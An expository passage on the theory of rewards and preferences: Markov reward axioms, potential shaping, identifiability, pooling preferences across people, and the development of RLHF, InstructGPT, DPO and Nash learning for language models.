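In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Proving or refuting this requires a definition of a goal. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference relation over histories (finite sequences of steps) and over lotteries on those histories.

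If such preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, every history h has a utility u(h), and the reward for a step can always be defined as the change in utility when that step is added to the history before it. These rewards sum to the utility of the whole history, but the engineers would need a separate number for each possible past, and the agent would have to remember its own past. It is therefore useful to know when a Markov reward is enough.

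The first difficulty is that a single discount factor can't represent every coherent set of preferences. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives the example of a traveller who walks along a cliff for ever on one of three parallel paths, and who can jump down to the next path but can't climb back up. Staying for ever has a utility of 50 on the high path, 0 on the middle path and 100 on the low path. Suppose that on the middle path the traveller values jumping now at 80 and jumping one step later at 70. Waiting reduces the gain over staying from 80 to 70, which fits a discount factor of 7/8. On the high path, the traveller values starting the descent now at 70 and one step later at 60. Staying is worth 50, so waiting reduces the gain from 20 to 10, which fits a discount factor of 1/2. The traveller can coherently mind delay more on the high path than on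 the middle one, but no single discount factor fits both.

Pitis's axioms for rational planning let the discount factor vary with the state and action. It may even exceed 1 for some steps, as long as future rewards are still discounted in the long run. With a fixed factor, some rewards can still give the best policy its correct utility, but they may put inferior policies in the wrong order. This is a serious drawback because an agent that is still learning has only inferior policies to choose from.

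In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) reach a similar result with fewer assumptions. They then add increasingly strong conditions to the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and work out what form the utility must take.

| Extra condition on the preferences | Utility of a step followed by the rest of the trajectory |
|---|---|
| None | A separate number for every trajectory |
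| Memorylessness: the past never changes how the person compares futures | r(step) + m(step) × utility of the rest |
| Additivity: the same holds when those futures are only some of the outcomes of a larger gamble | r(step) + utility of the rest |
| Path-obliviousness: only the starting and final states matter | φ(final state) − φ(starting state) |

Chess and freestyle swimming fit the last row because only the result counts, unlike in gymnastics and diving, where judges score the whole performance.

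### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues replace the extra conditions with one axiom that covers both discounted and undiscounted rewards. They call it temporal γ-indifference.

The undiscounted version of the axiom compares two coin tosses. Let A and B be two histories, and let t be one extra step, such as a quiet block. The first toss gives the robot either "t, then A" or just B. The second gives it either "t, then B" or just A. Both tosses offer an even chance of A or B and an even chance of t. The axiom requires the person to be indifferent between the tosses, so it doesn't matter which history the extra step delays.

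With discounting, delaying the better history does more harm than delaying the worse one, and the axiom adjusts the odds to compensate:

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A

Here t·A means t followed by A, ∼ means indifference, and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that can differ from step to step. Putting t in front of both histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t).

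According to the Markov Reward Theorem, preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and this fifth one if and only if there is a reward r(t) such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

and the person ranks lotteries by the expected value of u. Deriving the formula from the axioms takes only a few lines. The zero of a utility function is arbitrary, so let the empty history, in which nothing happens, have a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t alone. Now take A to be any history h and B to be the empty history. Both sides of the axiom must have the same expected utility. Multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is the formula.

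Only the scale of the reward remains arbitrary, because adding a constant to every step would change how each history compares with doing nothing.

The researchers also give a procedure for building the reward from a person's answers. It sorts the single steps from worst to best and finds break-even gambles between them, much as a decision analyst does with a standard gamble. To find the discount factor γ, it compares the utility of doing a step once with that of doing it twice. If one quiet block has a utility of −1 and two have −1.9, then −1.9 = −1 + γ × (−1), so γ is 0.9.

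### A pair of shoes

Suppose the robot delivers shoes one at a time. Step a delivers a left shoe and step b delivers the matching right shoe. The customer is indifferent among no delivery, a, b, aa and bb, since none of these provides a pair to wear, but prefers ab and ba to all of them.

No Markov reward can express this. Doing nothing has a utility of 0, so a and b must each have a reward of 0. The utility of ab is then r(a) + γ(a)r(b) = 0 for any discount factor γ(a), the same as doing nothing, although the customer prefers ab.

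The preferences violate the fifth axiom. Take t to be the left shoe, A the right shoe and B the empty history. The axiom then compares two gambles, shown here with even odds:

- a pair of shoes or nothing
- a left shoe or a right shoe

The customer prefers the first, which offers a chance of a pair, and would do so at any odds that γ(t) allows.

Adding memory to the state fixes this. If the state records which shoe the customer already has, "deliver a right shoe" becomes several different steps, each with its own reward.

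| Already delivered | Reward for a left shoe | Reward for a right shoe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Left shoe | 0 | 1 |
| Right shoe | 1 | 0 |

With no discounting, ab and ba now have a return of 1, and the other sequences have a return of 0. The axiom also holds, because getting a right shoe when you already have the left one is now a valuable step in itself, so each of the two gambles contains exactly one chance of completing a pair.

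The same problem occurs when engineers describe a task by listing acceptable policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A reward that made the four acceptable policies, from "always north" to "always west", equally good and better than any other would have to make all four moves equally good on every square. But then a policy that turned at every square would be just as good. Memory solves this problem too, because a penalty for turning is enough if the state includes the agent's last move.

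These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues wrote an algorithm that uses linear programming to find a suitable reward or report that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. Abbeel and Ng had valued rewards partly because they transfer to new environments, but no suitable reward for such a task can transfer between those two.

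Pitis describes a general way to build memory into the state when a person's preferences depend on the past. Two histories count as the same state if they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences about what to do next. By definition, those preferences then depend only on the current state. But even a small environment can produce infinitely many of these states, and a learner would need evidence about the reward in each.

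### Goals that break the other axioms

The chemotherapy researchers had to give death a finite penalty of −60. With that penalty, a gain of one point outweighs any added risk of death below about 1 in 60. Someone who considers death infinitely worse than any side effect rejects the continuity axiom, because no gamble that includes a chance of death is as good as a safe outcome. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that a reward can express this preference if it is a pair of numbers. A program compares policies on safety first and uses the other number only to break ties.

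But exact ties between probabilities are rare. A robot that followed this rule would take a detour of any length to lower the risk of an injury by one in a trillion. Few people live that way, so people who say "safety above everything" may often mean a very large finite penalty.

Limits on an average break the independence axiom. Suppose the shopkeeper wants as many deliveries as possible while keeping the robot's expected noise level at or below 10. Plan A makes 6 deliveries at a noise level of 10, and plan B makes 10 at a noise level of 12. The shopkeeper prefers A because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot stays home, where it makes no deliveries and no noise. Plan A then averages 3 deliveries at a noise level of 5, and plan B averages 5 at a noise level of 6. Both are within the limit, so the shopkeeper switches to B, even though the coin toss affected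 both plans equally. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such goals fall outside the reward hypothesis as they define it.

The softmax rule also conflicts with the independence axiom when it is derived from a bonus for varied choices. If the agent is indifferent between the canal path and the back lane, the bonus makes it prefer tossing a coin between them, but independence requires the toss to be as good as either route. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) removes the conflict by applying the axiom only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own randomizing.

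*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) raises a more philosophical objection, drawing on the work of the philosopher Ruth Chang. People's preferences may be incomplete because they can't compare some goods, such as happiness and justice, but a reward function has to put these goods on one scale. Treating the person as indifferent doesn't solve the problem. Someone indifferent between losing the pyramids and losing the giant panda would be swayed by a small extra loss on one side, such as a minor temple, while someone who can't compare the two might be no closer to a decision.

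A machine has to do something, and a complete ranking can describe whatever it does, but that ranking would belong to the machine's designers and not to the person. Another option is to keep several utility functions and treat one option as better only when all of them agree, as Greco and colleagues do in their necessary ranking. This represents the person more faithfully but leaves the machine without instructions when the functions disagree. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want engineers to know which goals they exclude by using rewards, but don't propose giving rewards up.

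### Different rewards with the same meaning

When a suitable reward exists, others usually express the same preferences. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare this with language, where "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but the same meaning. On this view, the meaning of a reward function is the order in which it ranks policies. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and two reward functions that produce the same order mean the same thing.

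The best-known way to change a reward without changing the best policy is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. The engineer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

For example, suppose a bridge halfway along the canal path has a potential of 10 and every other place has a potential of 0. With no discounting, the robot gains 10 when it reaches the bridge and loses 10 when it leaves.

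| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old reward | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −6 |
| New reward | −1 | −1 | 9 | −11 | −1 | −1 | −6 |

The return is the same, and so is the return of every other route from the depot to the customer. In general, shaping changes the undiscounted return by the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, which is constant if all routes share both. Without the loss on leaving the bridge, the robot would walk on and off it repeatedly, just as it could collect praise by walking back and forth.

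What people compare determines whether the data reveal shaping. Under the old reward, the first three blocks and the last three blocks of the canal path each sum to −3. Under the new reward, they sum to 7 and −13. Comparing such clips can therefore distinguish the two rewards, but comparing complete routes cannot. Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out these limits for many kinds of data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). The table gives some of the main cases, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose.

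| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of different lengths | None |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories with the same start | Potential shaping |
| Perfectly consistent choices between gambles on complete trajectories | Potential shaping; multiplying by a positive number |
| Actions chosen by a softmax rule | Potential shaping; moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same |
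| Optimal actions | All of the above; making rejected actions even worse |

Noise helps here for the same reason it did in Bradley's taste tests. If all clips are the same length, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, adding a constant to the reward at every step also can't be detected from the comparisons.

Undetected shaping is harmless if an engineer only wants the best route from the depot to the customer. But if the robot's next job can end in several places, the potentials at those places no longer cancel out, and the robot will head for the places with high potential even if nobody wants it there. An engineer who reads the rewards to learn what the shopkeeper cares about would also wrongly conclude that the shopkeeper likes the robot arriving at bridges and dislikes it leaving them.

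### Preferences or mistakes

The table assumes that the learner knows how a person's preferences turn into choices. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, drops that assumption. It describes behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. A planner can be rational, biased or perverse. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

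If a courier always takes the high street, for example, at least three explanations fit:

- The courier likes the high street and plans well.
- The courier hates the high street and always picks the worst option.
- The courier wants nothing and takes the high street out of habit.

More observations can't distinguish between these, because an explanation of each type can match the courier's behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data doesn't help either. Explanations like these three are about as simple as any account of the behaviour can be, while the true explanation, with human desires and a particular set of human biases, is probably more complicated.

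Asking the courier does not avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and a perverse planner would give perverse answers. The task isn't hopeless, though, since people infer one another's wishes every day by making assumptions, such as that someone who swears after missing a bus wanted to catch it. The theorem shows that such assumptions can't come from the data, so the designers of a learning system have to choose them.

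Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour may choose the wrong assumptions. Rust's estimates of Harold Zurcher's costs, for example, depended heavily on the assumed discount factor. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that the softmax model tolerates moderate errors about how people choose, while a model that assumes optimal behaviour is much more fragile. None of the standard models they studied tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the environment.

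The effect of a small error is less clear. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2023) that a tiny error in the model of a person can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward, though they had to construct the tiny error deliberately. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so engineers have reason to keep improving their models of people even if none is ever exact.

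### Planning for the worst case

When several rewards fit the data, most methods pick one and treat it as the truth. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) keep the whole set. They calculate the largest loss each possible decision could have under any reward in the set, then choose the decision for which this loss is smallest.

Wang and Boutilier had used the same principle to choose interview questions. Lazzati and Metelli extend it to sets of rewards defined by demonstrations, comparisons of trajectories and comparisons of policies, and to uses of a reward besides choosing a policy.

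In their illustration, a simulated person called Alice travels along a three-lane road and meets balls, squares and triangles, which give her rewards of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The program isn't given these numbers and has to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference in return is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, a mixture of the three kinds, leave every difference from −0.62 to 1.02 possible. The program's estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A program that picked an arbitrary reward that fit the feedback could be wrong by up to 1.64.

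The range includes negative numbers, so the six pieces of feedback do not establish which policy Alice prefers, and the program can report that it needs more feedback. Skalse and colleagues' analysis would show that the remaining rewards disagree, but not by how much.

The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set. If Alice's demonstrations are worse than the program assumes, the set may exclude her true reward, and the outcome could then be worse for her than the worst case the program calculates.

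### One reward for many people

The discussion so far has assumed one person with one reward, but in practice engineers often pool comparisons from many people and fit a single set of scores. *Distributional Preference Learning*, by Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2024), shows that fitting pooled comparisons in the usual way ranks the options by Borda count. This voting method scores each option by the total votes it would receive if everyone compared it with each of the others. The result follows because the Bradley-Terry model, as in Bradley's taste test, uses only each option's total wins. If people compare every pair equally often, the option with more wins gets the higher score.

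Suppose the robot can leave a parcel on the doorstep, with a neighbour or in a locker. Sixty customers find all three acceptable and slightly prefer the doorstep. The other forty live where thieves take parcels from doorsteps. Each customer compares every pair once and always chooses the option with the higher utility.

| Option | Utility for each of the 60 | Utility for each of the 40 | Average utility | Total wins |
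|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstep | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 120 |
| Neighbour | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 100 |
| Locker | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 80 |

The Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.27 for the doorstep, 0 for the neighbour and −0.27 for the locker. A robot trained on them would leave every parcel on the doorstep, even though that option has the lowest average utility, and forty customers would lose their parcels.

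A better algorithm could not fix this with the same data. If the doorstep had a utility of 0.85 for the forty instead of 0, they would give the same answers, but the doorstep would have the highest average utility, 0.94. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that comparisons from a mixed group may not determine which option is best on average.

The result also depends on which options people see. Suppose 55 customers prefer the doorstep to the locker and 45 prefer the reverse, so the doorstep scores higher. The engineers then add a third option, under the hedge. The 55 rank it last, and the 45 rank it between the locker and the doorstep. The locker now has 45 + 100 = 145 pairwise wins and the doorstep has 55 + 55 = 110, so the locker scores higher, even though nobody has changed their mind or would choose the hedge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare whatever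 the agent currently does, so a change in its behaviour can reorder the scores in the same way.

One argument for the Borda count is that it gives each person's answers equal weight and does not require anyone to decide whether one customer's 0.9 means the same as another's, a comparison many economists think is impossible. But engineers who fit a reward model rarely intend to use a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest predicting a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. The doorstep would then have a wide range, a sign that something the engineers have not recorded, such as where a customer lives, affects the answers. They could choose the option that does best for the people it suits least, or ask customers where they live.

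If people are somewhat inconsistent, their answers carry some information about how strongly they feel. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang, 2025) uses this to measure how far a method can fall short of the best average utility. It assumes that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a number β that sets how sharply choices depend on utility. At β = 10, a person chooses an option that is better by 0.1 about 73 per cent of the time. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

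For large β, they found that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback has a distortion of at least about β. At β = 20, people could end up with about a twentieth of the average utility available to them. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback doesn't fit scores, but looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. Its distortion is about β/2, and they prove that no method can guarantee less. If training must also keep the policy close to an earlier one, the distortion of the ordinary method can grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on how the engineers choose the pairs.

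These are worst cases, and a group whose members mostly agree may lose very little. But distortion rises with β, so the guarantee gets worse as each person answers more consistently. An engineer would normally want consistent answers from one person, but in a mixed group they hide how much the outcome matters to each person.

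## 2019 to 2026: language models and the separation of the two names

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. With only this training, it answers a question with whatever would usually follow in such texts, which may be false, rude or irrelevant. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers is better, so learning from comparisons suits language models.

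In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a policy. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and a complete answer is a trajectory.

### From cheerful stories to summaries

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used both names for the same work. Their abstract calls it "reward learning" and their introduction "human preference learning". They started from GPT-2, a language model made by their employer, OpenAI, and trained it to continue extracts from books in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. People read four continuations and picked the best. A reward model then learned to give each continuation y of an extract x a score r(x, y), using Luce's rule for the probability of each pick. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model on this score minus a penalty:

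R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

π(y | x) is the probability the model in training gives the continuation, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability the starting model gave it. In this section β is the strength of the penalty, not a measure of how reliably people choose. If training raises the probability of a continuation from 1 to 10 per cent, the logarithm is 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.23. The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

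Without the penalty, a model rewarded for cheerfulness starts to produce cheerful text that makes no sense. The penalty also keeps the model's output similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most reliable.

After training on 5,000 human choices for each style, people preferred the new continuations to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description. The results were worse for summaries, where models trained on 60,000 choices learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The hired labelers preferred these summaries to ones that people had written, but not to the first three sentences of the article. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking accuracy by looking for copied text. The preferences the model learned from the labelers also differed somewhat from the researchers' own.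 On one set of summaries, the researchers agreed with the labelers' choice among four only 46 per cent of the time, and with one another about 60 per cent.

A year later Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their labelers more carefully, answered their questions in a chat room and showed them two summaries at a time. Labelers now agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another, although agreement is easier with two options than with four. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 65,000 comparisons, wrote summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Part of the improvement came from length, because the models trained on comparisons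 wrote longer summaries, and correcting for this reduced the preference for them by about 5 percentage points.

Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to research on learning to rank, including Joachims's work on clicks. They used a method for ordering web pages to produce a reward.

### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method from summaries to almost any customer request. They started from versions of GPT-3 with up to 175 billion parameters and hired about 40 contractors.

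1. The contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 requests.
2. For each of 33,000 requests, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the model from step 1 to earn high scores on 31,000 customer requests, with a penalty at each token for drifting from where it started.

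The researchers called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the largest version's answers to those of GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where answers should use only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained invented information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it was no less biased on the tests the researchers used.

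Comparisons account for only part of the improvement over GPT-3, because training the model to imitate the contractors' answers had already made it clearly better. The contractors were also judging a model trained on their own preferences, so the researchers hired others who had supplied no training data. These new contractors preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original ones did. But neither group had written the customers' requests, so both had to guess what a customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues say that the model follows the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than "human values" in general.

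### One score per answer

Christiano and colleagues' reward model scored every step of a simulated robot's movement, but the reward models for summaries and for InstructGPT score only the finished answer. In Stiennon and colleagues' setup, the reward model gives no reward for any token before the last, and the discount factor is 1, so the reward is the utility of the whole answer. For example, if a four-token answer has a score of 5, its rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 5, and its return is 5.

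Ouyang and colleagues describe their set-up as a "bandit environment", in which the model receives one request, gives one answer, collects one reward and stops. This removes many of the difficulties with rewards. Nobody has to work out which step made an answer good, and it doesn't matter how heavily an agent discounts the future. The state contains all the text so far, so the reward can depend on how the parts of an answer fit together, as it had to for the pair of shoes. Two answers to the same request also start at the same point and run to the end, so the summed-reward and regret models predict the same preference between them.

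The score's zero point is arbitrary, as it is for any utility. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own answers scored 0 on average. But the scale matters during training, because the drift penalty is subtracted from the score. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

This simplification is less suitable for long conversations. If the best reply to a customer is a question, most of its value lies in the better answer it leads to. The score reflects that value only if the person comparing the replies thought ahead.

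### Two names for the same model

Rewards and utilities now differed so little that the choice of name became a matter of house style. Anthropic, another AI company, wrote "preference model" where OpenAI wrote "reward model". *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes reinforcement learning in which a preference model predicts the reward. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) uses the preference model's score as the reward and relates that score to choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. *WorldPM* (2025) gives "preference model" and "reward model" as synonyms.

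A model can predict people's preferences well and still work poorly as a reward. Anthropic's 2022 paper reports that its preference models become less well calibrated at high scores, so a higher reward doesn't necessarily mean a better answer. This is a minor fault when the model only has to predict which of two ordinary answers people will choose. It is more serious when the model supplies the reward, because training pushes the policy towards those high scores.

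Askell and colleagues also found that models that learned to rank answers did much better than models that learned only to imitate good ones when the answers could be better or worse by degrees, as summaries can. There was little difference when an answer was simply right or wrong, such as code that either passes its tests or doesn't.

### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning on a language model is slow and unstable, since the model has to keep writing new answers for the reward model to score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train the model directly on the comparisons, a method usually called DPO.

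For a request x, reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the policy π with the highest value of

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

where E is the average over answers y that π produces. The solution is known. To see why, define a policy π_r that multiplies the starting probability of each answer by an exponential of its reward:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

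Z(x) is the sum of the top line over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Putting this expression for r into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

β log Z(x) − β E[ log( π(y | x) / π_r(y | x) ) ]

The term with Z(x) does not depend on the policy. The remaining average is the KL divergence between π and π_r, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π_r.

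Suppose a customer asks the shop's chatbot about a parcel, and the chatbot has only three possible answers.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Best probability, β = 1 | Best probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the delivery time | 10% | 2 | 28% | 54% |
| "It is on its way" | 60% | 1 | 61% | 43% |
| "I don't know" | 30% | 0 | 11% | 3% |

With the stronger penalty, the vague answer remains the most likely because the chatbot started out giving it so often. Halving β gives the reward more weight.

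For a real language model nobody can calculate these probabilities, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by using the formula for the reward. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two rewards matters. Both answers respond to the same request, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

log-odds of preferring y₁ to y₂ = β log( π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) )

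Every term on the right is a probability that the two language models can compute. The loss for each comparison is still −log P, where P is the probability of the person's choice. But training now adjusts the policy directly, without fitting a separate reward model or generating new text from the policy.

For example, suppose the shopkeeper prefers the answer with the delivery time to "It is on its way". Before training, π and π_ref are the same, so both logarithms are zero, P is 50 per cent and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the probability of the preferred answer from 10 to 20 per cent and lowers the probability of the other from 60 to 50 per cent. With β at 1, the log-odds are log 2 − log(5/6) = 0.88, so P is 71 per cent and the loss is 0.35. The chatbot still gives the vague answer more often, but the formula measures only how far each probability has moved from its starting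 point. With β at 0.1, the same change would raise P only to 52 per cent, and training would push the probabilities further.

The loss can also fall while the chatbot becomes less likely to give the preferred answer. If the probability of the preferred answer drops from 10 to 8 per cent and that of the other answer drops from 60 to 30, P with β at 1 rises to 62 per cent. The lost probability has gone to "I don't know", which the shopkeeper didn't compare with anything. Researchers have seen the probability of preferred answers fall in this way in real training.

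Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 57 per cent for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, used with a reward model. People comparing summaries from the two methods preferred DPO's 58 per cent of the time. On news articles, which neither method's training had included, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36 per cent of the time and PPO's did so 26 per cent of the time.

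### The implicit reward

The subtitle of the DPO paper is *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Anyone who has the trained model and the starting model can calculate

β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

for any answer, and use the result as its reward. With the best probabilities for β = 1 in the chatbot example, the formula gives about 1.02, 0.02 and −0.98. These are the original rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with 0.98 subtracted from each.

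Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function is equivalent to the implicit reward of some policy. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the request and not on the answer, because they then lead to the same choices and the same best policy. DPO therefore fits the same Bradley-Terry model to the same comparisons, but writes the scores as changes in probability.

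This makes the name "reward learning" fit somewhat less well, because the trained model contains a reward but nobody uses that reward to train it. Other methods fit the name even less. SimPO drops the starting model from the formula, and KTO learns from a thumbs up or down on single answers rather than from comparisons.

### Policies that win comparisons

DPO keeps the assumption that each answer has a score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) drops it, and its method can guarantee more average utility than the usual one when people disagree. The method starts from a model that takes two answers at once and predicts the probability P(y ≻ y′ | x) that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. The only condition is that the probabilities of the two possible preferences add up to 1. This is literally a preference model, whereas Anthropic's preference models score one answer at a time.

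Kaufmann and colleagues note that a model of pairs has the advantage of allowing for cycles in preferences. Suppose the chatbot can answer briefly, in detail or with a joke. Seventy per cent of customers prefer the brief answer to the detailed one, 60 per cent prefer the detailed answer to the joke, and 80 per cent prefer the joke to the brief answer. If customers compare each pair equally often, the joke wins the most comparisons and gets the highest Bradley-Terry score. A chatbot trained only to maximize that score would always tell the joke, although most customers prefer the detailed answer to the joke.

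Nash learning treats the problem as a game. Two policies each propose an answer, and each tries to make its own answer the one people prefer. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its policy. In this example the equilibrium is to answer briefly one time in six, in detail three times in six and with a joke twice in six. Against a brief answer, this mixture wins

1/6 × 50% + 1/2 × 30% + 1/3 × 80% = 50%

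of the time, counting identical answers as an even split. It also wins 50 per cent against each of the others, so no rival policy can beat it more than half the time.

In practice, researchers penalize both players for drifting from the starting model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the game then has exactly one equilibrium. It is a "quantal response" equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often but not always.

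The equilibrium policy makes the style of an answer depend on chance, and a customer might reasonably object to that. If the cycle arises because customers want different things, it would be better to find out what each one wants. The policy is a fair compromise only if the chatbot can't tell customers apart.

"Preference learning" describes this method well, but "reward learning" does not, because the method doesn't give an answer a value of its own. It uses rewards only to solve the game. The probability of beating the current opponent can serve as a numerical reward for one round of training, but this probability changes whenever the opponent does.

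### When a separate reward model helps

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) observed that developers of the most capable models almost always trained a separate reward model, even though DPO solves the same problem in one stage. This is puzzling because a reward model learns about people only from the comparisons, so its scores for new answers can't add information about people that the comparisons lacked. Swamy and colleagues prove that training with or without a separate reward model leads to the same policy if training works perfectly and the reward models and policies can express the same functions.

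Their experiments gave a different result. They trained two versions of a model to summarize Reddit posts, using the same starting model, human comparisons and DPO algorithm for both. The first version trained directly on the human comparisons. For the second, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the human comparisons picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained on that pair. The second version won more often when GPT-4o was the judge. The second method could also improve a model that had already completed DPO on the human comparisons.

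Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations. Extra data was not a sufficient one, since nearly tripling the number of posts hardly helped. They favour the idea that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so learning a good reward model takes fewer comparisons than learning a good policy. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that score well under some simple reward model. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

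Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested one version of this explanation, that an implicit reward model is a worse judge because it also has to learn to produce good answers. They used the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is apparently much harder. On new networks, the implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 per cent of the time, slightly better than an ordinary reward model's 98.0 per cent. The implicit reward model could not produce a single correct route, so a model can learn to judge answers without learning to produce them.

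Razin and colleagues blame how the score is calculated. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, while an implicit one adds up the log probabilities of the specific tokens in it. "Your parcel comes at noon" and "Expect delivery at 12" mean the same but have almost no words in common, so raising the implicit reward of one may leave the other's unchanged or even lower it. In tests on six language models, implicit reward models did worse than ordinary ones when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, but about as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code.

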